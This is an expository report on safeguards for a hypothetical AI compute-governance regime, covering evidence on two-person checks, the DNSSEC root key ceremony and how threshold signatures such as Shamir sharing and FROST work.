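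In an independent check, a second person works from the original evidence without seeing the first person's result. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) recommends separating the operator and the checker in time and place. A checker who watches an operator read a procedure, look at a label and turn a valve will naturally assume that it was the right valve, even if the operator misread the label. A checker who arrives later and reads the label is likely to notice the mistake. Some actions can't wait for a later check, for instance because an error would shut down critical equipment. In those cases the operator and the checker identify the component separately and agree on what to do, and then the checker watches the operator do it. The guide calls this form of joint action concurrent dual verification.

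Joint action and second approvals can prevent a bad act, but an independent check usually comes too late to do so. An inspector who re-examines a seal the next day can still expose a false pass, but nobody can undo the copying of a secret key.

### Where the promised 1% comes from

If two inspectors each miss 10% of violations, and their misses are independent, they will both miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1). The U.S. Department of Energy uses the same reasoning when it says that two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

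The chance that two inspectors both miss a violation is the first inspector's chance of missing it multiplied by the second's chance of missing a violation that the first has missed. If each inspector working alone misses 10% of violations, the second figure may be well above 10%, because the violations that one inspector misses tend to be the hard ones, or because the second inspector trusts the first. If it is 60%, the pair misses 6% of violations. If the second inspector signs whatever the first has signed, it is 100%, and the pair misses 10%, the same as one inspector.

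The promise also depends on either inspector being able to raise the alarm alone. The table extends the earlier example of 1,000 sealed enclosures, ten of which had been opened, to two independent inspectors, each with the error rates from Judi See's experiment.

| | Opened enclosures reported (of 10) | Intact enclosures wrongly suspected (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 8.5 | 347 |
| Two inspectors, either may report | 9.8 | 572 |
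| Two inspectors, both must agree | 7.2 | 121 |

Two inspectors who must agree before they report miss more opened enclosures than one inspector working alone. If either can report without the other's agreement, they miss almost none but suspect more than half of the intact enclosures. A regime could examine an enclosure more closely whenever either inspector suspects it, and make an accusation only if that examination confirms the suspicion.

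### People do less when someone else is checking

Two people who know they share a task may each put in less effort than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, looked for it among 36 participants in a simulated chemical plant control room. Each participant did arithmetic, exchanged coolant and monitored an automated system that issued 144 reports in about 48 minutes. Verifying a report required opening two sets of raw data. Some participants worked alone. The others believed that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same reports and that only the team's result would count.

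People working alone fully checked an average of 112 reports, compared with 85 for people with a partner. Two partners together covered 125, not significantly more than one person alone. If both partners had been as diligent as the people working alone, and had skipped reports independently of each other, they would have covered about 137. At their actual level of effort, independent partners would have covered about 120. The pairs fell short because each partner did less, not because both skipped the same reports. The experiment had too few participants to rule out a modest advantage for pairs. It measured checking rather than error detection, since the automated system never made a mistake.

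In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), participants who shared the monitoring and expected only their team to be evaluated each found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Together, two such partners did no better than one person. Teammates who expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment monitored about as well as people working alone, and their teams benefited from the second person.

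An inspectorate that secretly plants tampered seals could copy this with little extra effort by scoring each inspector separately, so that an inspector who misses a seal doesn't get credit when a partner catches it.

Checks made one after the other have a similar weakness. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) summarises an experiment that Cymek and Manzey published in 2022, in which two people checked the quality of chemical products in turn. The second person gradually checked less often after seeing that the first made almost no errors, and then missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole job alone.

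In its own experiment, *Lean back or lean in?* replaced the first checker with a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone, and others received boards on which the robot had already marked defects. The robot marked every defect correctly until the last quarter of the task, when it missed five. Students working alone found 4.2 of these five on average, compared with 3.3 for students working after the robot. Yet both groups searched almost the whole surface of the boards and rated their effort as high. The students who worked after the robot probably looked less attentively, although the experiment didn't measure attention directly.

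This experiment is unusually close to AI verification, because inspectors of AI servers would also search circuit boards and might use software to mark suspicious parts. Planted faults might reveal a loss of attention that would not show up in a record of where an inspector looked and for how long. Inspectors could also finish their own search before they see the software's marks.

A different weakness of joint action is that an observer can watch a substitution without noticing it. *The Effect of Job Performance Aids on Quality Assurance* (Fosshage) describes a test in which 24 observers with no quality assurance experience watched an assembler build Lego models and deliberately make mistakes. The observers almost always noticed when the right pieces were in the wrong arrangement. In six other faults, a piece had the wrong markings, and observers caught five of these only 8% to 25% of the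 time. A checklist had only a limited effect.

Most studies of second checks deal with honest mistakes, but the observers in this one faced someone altering the product on purpose, as a disloyal partner would. A prover could similarly swap an approved component for one that looks almost identical. Experienced inspectors should do better than novices if they know which small differences matter.

### Required double checks in hospitals

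Children's hospitals have double-checked medicines for decades, so they show what can happen to a two-person rule once it becomes routine. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) sent observers to nine wards of one children's hospital, where they watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the medical records to find errors.

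Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses complied in more than 90% of cases, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. Another 3,296 were what researchers call primed checks, in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as what the dose should be.

The required checks showed no significant benefit. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The 36 independent checks were too few to show what effect independence would have had.

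The result was different where nurses had a choice. They made a second check for 416 of the 1,577 doses that did not require one, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may check more attentively when they have their own reason to, or the nurses who ask for a second check may already be more careful. Westbrook and colleagues observed the nurses' choices rather than assigning checks at random, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

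Each double check of a dose took 6.4 minutes on average. If second checks of seals took as long, a site with 1,000 enclosures would need about 107 hours for them. A team with only a few days on site would be tempted to call out its findings and sign the forms together.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip double checks and what might help. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, a belief that the risk was low, and having no second nurse available. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague. An inspection team would face the same difficulty if its most junior member had to check the leader's work.

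Only four of the 14 studies tested remedies, such as reminders, training with feedback, and barcode systems that record each check. Some of these improved compliance, but Zhao and colleagues describe the evaluations as limited and inconsistent. They also warn that a record of a second check does not prove that it was independent. Counting signatures under a treaty would not prove independence either.

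Working conditions explain part of the problem. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) draws on 230 hours of observation in three English children's wards. The rooms meant for preparing medicines were too small, so staff usually prepared medicines at the nurses' station, amid alarms, doorbells and questions from parents. Formal checks did not fit into this way of working. Two inspectors sharing one screen in a narrow aisle between servers would find it equally hard to check independently, even if their instructions required it.

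Competent staff can neglect a double check even when they know they are in an exercise. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a hospital simulation in which participants correctly handled a median of six out of eight errors and hazards, but carried out a median of only one of the seven steps in the double check.

### Two officials and one bribe

Bribery is a harder test for a pair, because the briber can offer money to both. In an experiment with 192 participants in Munich, adding a second official increased corruption (Schikora 2011, *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*). If two officials decided independently and both had to agree, corruption would fall: with one official in four willing to complete a corrupt deal, about 6% of deals would succeed.

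One player, the briber, could offer an official up to 12 units of money, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favour worth 16 units, which cost the official 4 units and the public 24. The official could instead keep the money and do nothing, which cost the public only 4. Depending on the session, the public's losses fell on other participants or reduced a donation to Doctors Without Borders. An official earned most in a single round by taking the money and refusing the favour, but the same people played together for ten rounds, so a favour could bring further bribes.

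In two of the four versions, a pair of officials decided jointly. Each first chose separately. If they disagreed, each learned the other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. If they then failed to agree, there was no deal, so an honest official could always veto it.

| | One official | Two officials, each paid the full bribe | Two officials sharing the bribe |
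|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt deals that succeeded | 25% | 47% | 42% |
| Deals that both officials favoured at the first vote | – | 24% | 22% |
| First-vote disagreements that ended in corruption | – | 73% | 53% |

If the first votes had been final, with the veto applying at once, corruption would have been about as common as with one official. It increased when officials who had opposed a deal later gave up their veto. The messages help explain why they did. Schikora sorted 132 statements by argument. In 56% of them, officials argued for dealing with the briber in a way that would bring in more money over time, and in only 12% did they mention the harm to others.

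Even at the first vote, both officials favoured corruption far more often than the 6% expected if they had voted independently. Partners stayed together for all ten rounds, so earlier discussions probably influenced later first votes. Pairs also bargained better than individuals. They were more likely to return the favour for a large bribe, and bribers offered more when the pair had to share the money. Having to pay larger bribes might deter a small firm but would matter little to a state.

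The experiment was small, with only 28 pairs of officials, and it left out important features of real corruption. Participants were anonymous and earned about €14 on average, and the instructions did not mention bribery. An honest official could refuse a deal but could not report the partner who wanted it. A real custodian could report a disloyal colleague, who would therefore risk prison just by suggesting a bribe. The result is therefore better evidence of what happens when partners discuss a shared reward than of how often vetted custodians would take bribes.

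In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) tested pairs of bribers. Pairs offered no less than individuals when the game was played once, but bribes fell when it was repeated. A company could apply this by requiring two managers to approve payments that might reach an inspector. A verifier can't impose such a rule on a foreign intelligence service, so it has to rely on the people on its own side.

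Partners may also lie without being bribed if both gain from it. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* describes a game that Weisel and Shalvi published in 2015. Two players each rolled a die in private. The first reported a number to the second, who then reported one too. They could win money only if the numbers matched, and a pair of fives, for example, was worth €5 to each. Honest players would match about one time in six. According to *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*, players reported significantly more matches than that, and more than people who rolled and reported alone. Wouda and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment and found a similar but smaller effect. In *Collaborative Dishonesty*, children who rolled dice for stickers were more likely to cheat if a partner also benefited.

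An inspectorate could accidentally give paired inspectors a reason to repeat each other's answers, by treating matching reports as a sign of good work or by making both inspectors spend another day on site when they disagree. Managers would do better to reward inspectors for finding planted faults, and to look more closely when a pair has agreed perfectly for a long time.

### Why more checkers can make a system less safe

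Scott Sagan, who co-wrote the guides to insider threats, argued in 2004 that adding nuclear security guards could reduce security. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarises his three reasons. Backups may share a weakness, as on a DC-10 airliner whose separate hydraulic lines all ran through the part of the fuselage destroyed in an accident. People may shirk because they expect others to do the checking. They may also take greater risks because they rely on the backup.

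Norman illustrates shirking with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because of switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had helped review the spacecraft. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the problem, although a single crash can't prove it.

Relying on a backup could be dangerous in firmware signing. An engineer who knows that two reviewers will examine a file may test it less thoroughly, while the reviewers assume that the engineer has tested it as usual. The file then gets less scrutiny than before, despite the extra steps.

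Norman adds a fourth reason: dedicated employees defeat security measures that get in the way of their work. They prop open locked doors, for example, or write down passwords that are hard to remember. Similarly, a custodian might lend a colleague an access card so that an urgent repair can go ahead. The colleague can then do alone what the rule requires two people to do.

Shirking can outweigh the benefit of adding people. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan in which each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Two or three people then do better than one, but a large enough crew does worse. Suppose one person catches 90% of violations and each extra person lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. Two or three people would together catch 94%, four would catch 91%, and five only 83%. An inspectorate that already has two attentive checkers may therefore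 gain more from protecting their independence than from adding a third checker.

Partners who trust each other may also protect each other. Missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base worked in crews of two, because no single officer may launch a nuclear missile. In January 2014, the public learned that officers there had cheated on tests by sharing answers by text message. The pass mark was 90%, but officers believed they needed perfect scores for promotion. Investigators discovered the cheating while looking into illegal drugs. By the end of January, the Air Force had implicated 92 officers, and it removed nine commanders that March.

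The cheating was on written tests, not missile launch controls, so it does not show that two officers would have agreed to an unauthorised launch. But a two-person rule depends on partners reporting each other, and this cheating came to light through an unrelated inquiry, not a partner's report. An inspectorate could look for smaller signs of misplaced loyalty, such as two inspectors filling in each other's logs, before anything serious depends on their willingness to object.

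### What a useful second person needs

Suppose a verifier wants two reviewers to approve each version of a chip's firmware. Both need enough skill to recognise a harmful change and enough time to examine the source code. They work in separate rooms and submit their verdicts to a system that reveals neither until it has received both. This prevents either reviewer from influencing the other before both have voted.

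If the two reviewers disagree, a third could examine the file without knowing who voted for what, while the original verdicts stay on record. The first two should not negotiate until one gives way. A third reviewer would keep one mistaken or disloyal reviewer from blocking an urgent repair, but would also make corruption somewhat easier, because an attacker would need any two of three people instead of two particular ones. For a change that can wait, the verifier could keep a strict veto.

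The verifier should score each reviewer separately by occasionally giving them test files with planted faults. It should pair reviewers who don't share a manager or a bonus, and change the pairs so that two people don't learn over many rounds what they can get away with together. Reviewers also need a safe way to report a partner who proposes a corrupt deal. Otherwise, a refusal stops that deal, but the disloyal partner can try again with someone else.

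All this is expensive, so the verifier has to choose where to use it. Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving required double checks for higher-risk situations. In an AI regime, these would include approving firmware for every chip or certifying a new device key. For seals, a second inspector could independently examine a random sample instead of all 1,000, and the first inspector should not know in advance which seals will be in it.

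Some tasks need joint action instead, because a later check can't repair the damage. For example, two people should be present when someone handles an unencrypted secret key, which is one reason to hold key ceremonies. The observer should know which substitutions are possible and compare serial numbers and markings with an independent list, since novices in the Lego test often missed wrong markings.

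### How far students and nurses resemble custodians

The students in the monitoring experiments had little at stake and would never see the consequences of a missed failure, whereas a custodian has years of training and a career to lose. There is also evidence that responsibility can make people in groups try harder. The University of Münster's *Teamarbeit und Synergie in Gruppen* reports this effect in and outside the laboratory, mainly where people felt that others depended on them individually. It lists a 2022 article in which Hüffmeier and colleagues conclude that people in field settings often work harder in groups instead of loafing. This fits Cymek's result, since individual feedback also made each person's contribution matter.

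An inspector who examines hundreds of intact seals does repetitive work and rarely finds anything, much like the students monitoring a reliable machine. A custodian who helps sign firmware four times a year has less time to grow bored and knows that others are watching. Loafing is therefore likely to be more common among inspectors and data analysts than among key custodians.

Nurses resemble treaty staff more closely in one respect, because they are trained professionals whose errors can kill. Yet they rarely checked independently, which is a strong reason to doubt that serious consequences alone will make a second person do so. But a nurse may give many doses in a shift while patients wait, whereas a verifier can schedule an approval days in advance. Nurses also look for honest mistakes, not for wrong doses that someone is trying to hide, so hospital studies can't show how well a second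 check detects deliberate concealment.

The bribery experiments may exaggerate the danger, because their players risked neither prison nor disgrace, which probably made corruption easier. They may also understate it, because the players dealt with small sums and strangers, whereas an intelligence service can spend years studying two custodians, offer each of them something different, and threaten them. Requiring a second person makes such an operation harder but not impossible. The gang that robbed the Northern Bank coerced two employees at once.

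For an AI agreement between rivals, the choice of partner may matter more than any of these differences. Two American custodians could receive the same order from their government, and neither would have a reason to expose the other. An American and a Chinese custodian would have no common employer to protect, and each government would gain from exposing the other's cheating. Pairing them makes a secret deal between them less likely, but it also lets either government stop the work by ordering its custodian to refuse.

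## What does a key ceremony protect against?

A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed and recorded procedure for creating, using or destroying an important key. It extends joint action from two people to a larger group. The best-documented example protects the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which turns a name such as example.org into a computer's numerical address. A set of standards called DNSSEC lets operators sign their parts of the directory, and since 2010 the signatures have formed a chain that starts from one key, the root key. Someone who secretly used that key and could also intercept a victim's traffic could forge the answer for any name.

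The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit in California, manages the root key through its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which publishes under the name IANA. Verisign, an American company, holds a separate working key that signs the entries at the top of the directory. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, staff and outside custodians meet about four times a year to sign Verisign's working keys for the next three months.

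### Who has to attend

The ceremonies alternate between two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists seven cryptographic officers for each site, seven recovery-share holders and twelve backup representatives. The officers are unpaid volunteers, and none may work for ICANN, PTI or Verisign. Three of a site's seven officers must be present to activate its HSM. The recovery-share holders do not normally attend, but five of the seven could restore the backups if both sites lost their working equipment.

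PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles to reach and use the key. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together, two safe controllers open one safe each, and three officers open the deposit boxes that hold the HSM's activation cards. The hosting company Stackscale says the minimum in practice is nine, because a second administrator and a second witness stay in the main room while the first pair is in the safe room.

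ICANN recently began replacing its old Keyper HSMs with Luna devices from the French company Thales. For both models, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers for activation and five of seven shares for recovery. The Luna devices are backed up on other HSMs instead of smart cards. Under the policy, they must meet at least level 3 of the current US security standard, whereas the Keypers had to meet level 4 of the previous one.

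### One ceremony, step by step

On 12 November 2026, staff and officers met in Culpeper to sign the working keys for the first quarter of 2027. *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*, by Verisign's Duane Wessels and published on CircleID, describes the order of events at such a meeting.

The participants first open two safes, one holding the HSMs and the other holding the officers' smart cards, each in its own deposit box. Each officer brings a metal key to one box. Dividing access guards against secret use, because no single person can reach both an HSM and enough cards to operate it. The internal witness follows the printed script and records the time of each step and any departure from the script, which helps to catch mistakes. The equipment comes out of numbered bags that show whether they have been opened, so participants can also notice if someone has substituted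 a device since the last ceremony.

Next, the administrator starts a laptop kept in the safe. It runs from a DVD that nobody can alter once it is made. IANA publishes the disc's contents and fingerprint so that outsiders can examine the software. This step is meant to prevent anyone from substituting a doctored program. Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2014), used by a different DNS operator, has the administrator compute the disc's fingerprint, which takes about nine minutes, and read it aloud four digits at a time.

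The officers then hand over their cards, and the HSM accepts them one at a time. Enough officers must stay in the room for as long as the HSM is active. Otherwise, a staff member could wait until they left and sign something else.

The file that Verisign wants signed arrives on a USB stick. Verisign sent it to IANA a month or two earlier, so someone could have changed it in the meantime. The laptop displays the file's fingerprint as 32 English words, which people can compare by ear more easily than 64 letters and digits. A Verisign representative proves their identity and employment, then reads out the words from Verisign's own copy while the others check the screen. If someone had replaced the file, or loaded last quarter's by mistake, the words would differ.

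The administrator tells the program to sign. The file divides the quarter into nine overlapping periods, and the HSM signs a list of keys for each. Each signature, and so each list, can be valid for at most 21 days.

Staff return the cards and HSM to sealed bags and lock them in the safes. Anyone who wanted to use the key before the next ceremony would have to open the safes and bags, and the broken seals might reveal this.

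Finally, IANA publishes the evidence. For the November meeting, *Root KSK Ceremony 63* offers footage from three audit cameras, the script with the witness's notes, the laptop's software, and logs from the laptop and the HSM. IANA also streamed the meeting live. These records make it hard for participants to deny later what they did, and let people who were not there look for errors that everyone in the room missed.

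### What the witnesses cannot see

The officers can see a laptop screen and the sealed HSM, but not what the HSM is computing. They depend on the staff who write the script and maintain the signing software. A malicious program could display Verisign's file, sign it correctly and also have the HSM sign a second file. Anyone can verify the signatures that come out of a ceremony, but this does not prove that the HSM made no others.

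Publishing the software helps only if the disc in the laptop contains the published version. In Packet Clearing House's script, the laptop starts from the disc before computing the disc's fingerprint, so a doctored disc could display the expected fingerprint. Baker and colleagues described the same weakness in chips whose firmware attests to itself. A participant could reduce the risk by checking the disc on their own computer before the laptop starts.

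If the HSM generated predictable keys, its maker could work out the root key without entering the building, and no camera would record it. ICANN tests new devices on film before using them, but a test of whether an HSM works is unlikely to find a well-hidden backdoor.

The custodians' independence also depends on the organisation that appoints them. Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, IANA selects the candidates, arranges their background checks and may retire officers after five years. Eleven of the 14 current officers started in 2022 or later. An organisation that wanted compliant officers could install them within a few years. There is no sign that IANA has done this, and it publishes the officers' names and countries.

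PTI puts the chance of finding a group willing to collude at less than one in a million, assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest. This is correct if each person's dishonesty is independent of the others'. With one administrator, one witness, two possible controllers for each safe and seven officers, at least three of whom must collude, the chance is about one in 11 million. But the administrator, witness and controllers all work for ICANN or PTI. If a manager could direct them all, the officers would be the only remaining safeguard, and the chance that at least three of the seven are dishonest is about one in 270.

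Even that figure may overstate the protection. The officers take home only the keys to their deposit boxes, while the cards stay in ICANN's building. IANA's policy sets the same published PIN, 11223344, for every card. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill the boxes open in an emergency, provided they film it. Staff willing to break the rules could do the same without filming. If all the staff colluded, the officers would mainly help to detect the breach, because they might notice a damaged lock or an unfamiliar seal at the next ceremony.

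The US government is best placed to make the staff act together, because both sites are in the United States and ICANN's contract with PTI keeps the work there. Only one of the 14 officers lives in the United States, and the seven at each site live in seven different countries, so no government could command three of them just because they live in its country. But if the staff could drill open the boxes, the government could secretly order them to do so without involving the officers.

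The United States considered spreading the power more widely. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, one of the options it published in 2008, shows several organisations each holding a share of the root key, so an order to one of them would not have been enough.

Nobody has publicly reported a misuse of the root key since 2010. IANA (2026) announced that the key's controls had passed a sixteenth consecutive outside audit without exceptions. An audit can show that staff followed their procedures, but it is weaker evidence that the HSMs have no hidden flaw or that the controls would stop a state that has not yet tried to interfere.

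### A jammed safe, a pandemic and absent custodians

In the most serious interruptions so far, checks could not go ahead as planned. In February 2020, the day before a ceremony, staff in El Segundo found that a safe would not open because its lock had failed. A locksmith had to drill it open, and the ceremony took place on 16 February, four days late. Verisign already had signatures for the rest of the quarter, so internet users noticed nothing.

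The pandemic was harder to plan for because it affected the custodians at both sites at once. On 7 April 2020, IANA revised its policy to allow signatures further in advance. On 23 April it signed keys for three calendar quarters in one ceremony, and it did so again in February 2021. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, report that officers attended remotely and that normal meetings resumed only in 2022.

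Signing ahead kept the directory working, but it meant approving keys many months before anyone would use them. IANA limited the danger by withholding the later signatures until they were nearly due. Both operators and their executives must now agree before IANA signs ahead.

If officers cannot travel, the disaster procedure lets them send their box keys by courier in sealed packaging. Staff then have everything they need to activate the HSM, and the officers can only watch. Once enough officers can attend, an extraordinary ceremony must be held and the boxes given new keys. The procedure therefore prevents a blocked check but weakens the protection against secret use.

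Ordinary absences have caused less trouble. Each site can hold a ceremony with four of its seven officers missing. IANA replaces at most one officer per ceremony for long service, though resignations can lead to more replacements. The recovery group can lose only two of its seven shares. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky, who held one of them, died in 2021, and no successor took the post until the following year. IANA asks every holder to prove once a year that they still have their share, which is an easy way to discover a loss before an emergency.

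### The new root key of October 2026

On 11 October 2026, a new root key, generated in April 2024, replaced the one in use since 2018, in only the second such change. ICANN had planned to change the key every three years, but the pandemic delayed it. Staff then generated a replacement in April 2023 but abandoned it because the manufacturer was going to end support for the HSMs before the key would have been retired. A supplier's commercial decision delayed the change even though every custodian had done their job.

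Most of the work of replacing the DNS root key happened outside the ceremony room. Computers that check DNS signatures need to have the new key before it replaces the old one. IANA published it in January 2025, and most of these computers learned to trust it automatically after seeing it for 30 days. Wessels and Arends report that after about 500 days, more than 95% of the computers that report which root keys they trust had the new one. In 2017, ICANN postponed the first root key change by a year because of similar but unreliable data.

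The operators also prepared for problems with the new key. The logs in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* show that, in El Segundo on 12 August 2026, the HSM signed the lists needed for the change and others for delaying or reversing it. If the new key had caused widespread failures, Verisign could have returned to the old one without waiting for the officers to fly in.

On 15 October ICANN announced that the switch to the new root-zone key had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS, *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes two of the reports. One administrator said that older mail servers could no longer look up signed domains, so messages were stuck. A router owner found that the device's firmware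 contained only the old key. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

In an AI regime, these would be blocked checks affecting provers who had done nothing wrong. If 5% of 4 million AI accelerators missed a change of root key, 200,000 would reject valid firmware or licences. A regime would need to publish each new key long in advance and measure how many chips had accepted it. This would not work for a key whose fingerprint is permanently fused into the chips, so the design would have to leave room for a successor key from the start.

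### Root keys and working keys for AI

A ceremony suits a key that signs rarely. The DNS root key is used on a few afternoons a year, while Verisign's working key signs new data whenever the root zone changes. No officer watches Verisign's signatures. However, PTI forbids anyone who helps control one key from helping to control the other.

An AI regime could divide its keys in the same way. Custodians would use a root key a few times a year to certify working keys, which would sign firmware, licences and the certificates that identify genuine chips.

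| Key | How often it would sign | What a ceremony could cover | Further controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root key | A few times a year | Every use | Custodians from separate blocs |
| Firmware key | At each release, and for urgent repairs | Planned releases | Two independent reviewers and a public log |
| Licence key | Continuously | Creating and replacing the key | A limit on licences, tied to the register of chips |
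| Factory key for chip certificates | Once for each new chip | Creating and replacing the key | Comparing certificates issued with chips made |

A ceremony would suit planned firmware releases fairly well. Petrie and colleagues suggested that guarantee processors might need an update every three months, which is about as often as the DNS ceremonies take place. But a ceremony would be too slow for urgent repairs. IANA commits to being able to hold one at 30 days' notice, and a prover that knew of a flaw in the monitoring firmware could hide a lot of training in a month. The regime would therefore need an emergency procedure for the firmware key, with fewer people and a full review afterwards.

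A key ceremony protects licences even less. If each of 4 million chips needed its own licence every month, the licence key would have to sign about 48 million times a year, or three times every two seconds. A machine would do this automatically. Its administrator could issue licences to an undeclared data centre without touching the root key, so even a perfect record of the last root ceremony would not reveal it.

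Short-lived certificates can limit the damage from a stolen key. Someone who stole only Verisign's working key could use it for at most 21 days before its signed list expired. An insider who also took the lists for later periods could continue to the end of the quarter or slightly beyond. An AI regime could close that gap by having the verifier keep the later certificates and release each one when it is due, as IANA did during the pandemic. The verifier could then withhold the next certificate for a suspect key, but it could also stop an honest prover's chips by withholding one without good reason.

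Witnesses would also face a harder task than in Culpeper. A DNS request is a short list of keys, and the person who reads out its fingerprint works for the company that made it. Firmware may contain hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and a matching fingerprint shows only that the file on the laptop is the one somebody approved. The firmware's independent reviewers should therefore read out the fingerprint at an AI ceremony, each from their own build. Otherwise, one dishonest reviewer could approve bad firmware, and the ceremony would only document its signing. A vendor could still keep its code confidential, because publishing a fingerprint does not reveal the file.

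## How does threshold signing work, and when does it fail?

A key ceremony has witnesses, but the complete key still sits inside one HSM, and anyone who extracted it could sign alone. Threshold signing splits the key into n shares, one for each custodian. Any k custodians can sign together, but fewer than k cannot. This is called a k-of-n scheme. In a 2-of-3 scheme, for example, any two of the three custodians can sign.

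### Hiding a number on a line

Adi Shamir published the mathematics behind threshold signing in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). The paper starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method needs only one number per person.

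Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws a line with that slope whose height at position zero is 7. The line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16, and each custodian receives one of these points. Two points determine a line, so any two custodians can redraw it and read off the secret at position zero. One custodian alone cannot recover the secret, because lines through a single point can have any height at zero.

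With ordinary arithmetic, a share could still reveal something about the secret. If custodian 1 knew that the slope was a positive whole number, a share of 10 would rule out every secret of 10 or more. Shamir therefore uses clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a chosen prime. With 11 as the prime, the shares 10, 13 and 16 become 10, 2 and 5.

Custodians 1 and 2 recover the secret by doubling the first share and subtracting the second. That gives 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which wraps round to 7. Custodian 1 alone now learns nothing, because for each of the eleven possible secrets exactly one slope produces a share of 10, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope. Real schemes work the same way with primes of 76 digits or more. For a 3-of-n scheme, the dealer draws a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

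Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Three executives insert their cards into a machine, which rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir noted that the machine holds no secret and so needs no protection against inspection, but this is true only between signatures. The machine holds the whole key while it signs, and an engineer who had altered it could keep a copy. The engineer could then sign anything alone, and the executives would still believe that every signature needed three of them.

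### Signing without rebuilding the key

Custodians can avoid that moment by using a signature that they can calculate in pieces. To make a Schnorr signature, the signer picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, for each message. The signer then hashes the message, the public key and a public value derived from the nonce to get another number, the challenge. The main part of the signature is the nonce plus the challenge times the private key. Because this formula uses only addition and multiplication, several people can each calculate part of it and add the results.

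Suppose custodians 1 and 2 want to sign a firmware file and the challenge is 5. To recover the secret, they would double the first share and subtract the second, so custodian 1 uses a weight of 2 and custodian 2 uses a weight of −1.

| | Custodian 1 | Custodian 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Share | 10 | 2 | Never calculated |
| Nonce + 5 × weight × share | 4 + 100 = 104 | 3 − 10 = −7 | – |
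| Partial signature after wrapping at 11 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Someone who held the whole key, 7, and used a nonce of 7 would get 7 + 5 × 7 = 42, which also wraps to 9. The two custodians have made the same signature without either learning the key or the other's share.

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a complete threshold signing protocol. A coordinator, usually a computer, passes messages between the custodians' devices in two rounds.

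In the first round, each device generates two nonces and sends the coordinator a commitment to each, a public value that fixes the nonce without revealing it. In the second round, the coordinator sends every device the message and the full list of commitments. Each device checks that its commitments are on the list. It hashes the message, the list, the group's public key and the custodian's number, and multiplies its second nonce by the result. This ties the partial signature to one message and one group of signers, which prevents a type of forgery that worked against earlier schemes. The device returns its partial signature and deletes its nonces.

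The coordinator adds up the partial signatures and checks the total against the group's public key. The result looks to anyone else like an ordinary signature from a single signer. Some versions of FROST produce signatures that existing software for Ed25519, a common signature type, can check, so a chip that already checks Ed25519 signatures would need no redesign.

A corrupt coordinator cannot forge a signature, even with k − 1 accomplices among the custodians. The coordinator can block a signature by failing to pass on messages, but the custodians can exchange messages directly instead.

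Reusing a nonce would expose the custodian's share. If custodian 1 used the nonce 4 again with a challenge of 6, the partial signature would be 3 instead of 5, and anyone who saw both partial signatures could work out that the share is 10. If an administrator restores a signing device from a backup, the device must therefore never reuse its old nonces.

A disloyal custodian can also disrupt FROST without forging anything, because one wrong partial signature spoils the signing attempt. The coordinator can identify who sent it and start again with someone else, but cannot tell whether a silent custodian has refused or lost the connection. An add-on protocol called ROAST is designed to complete the signature despite disloyal or silent custodians, provided enough honest ones remain.

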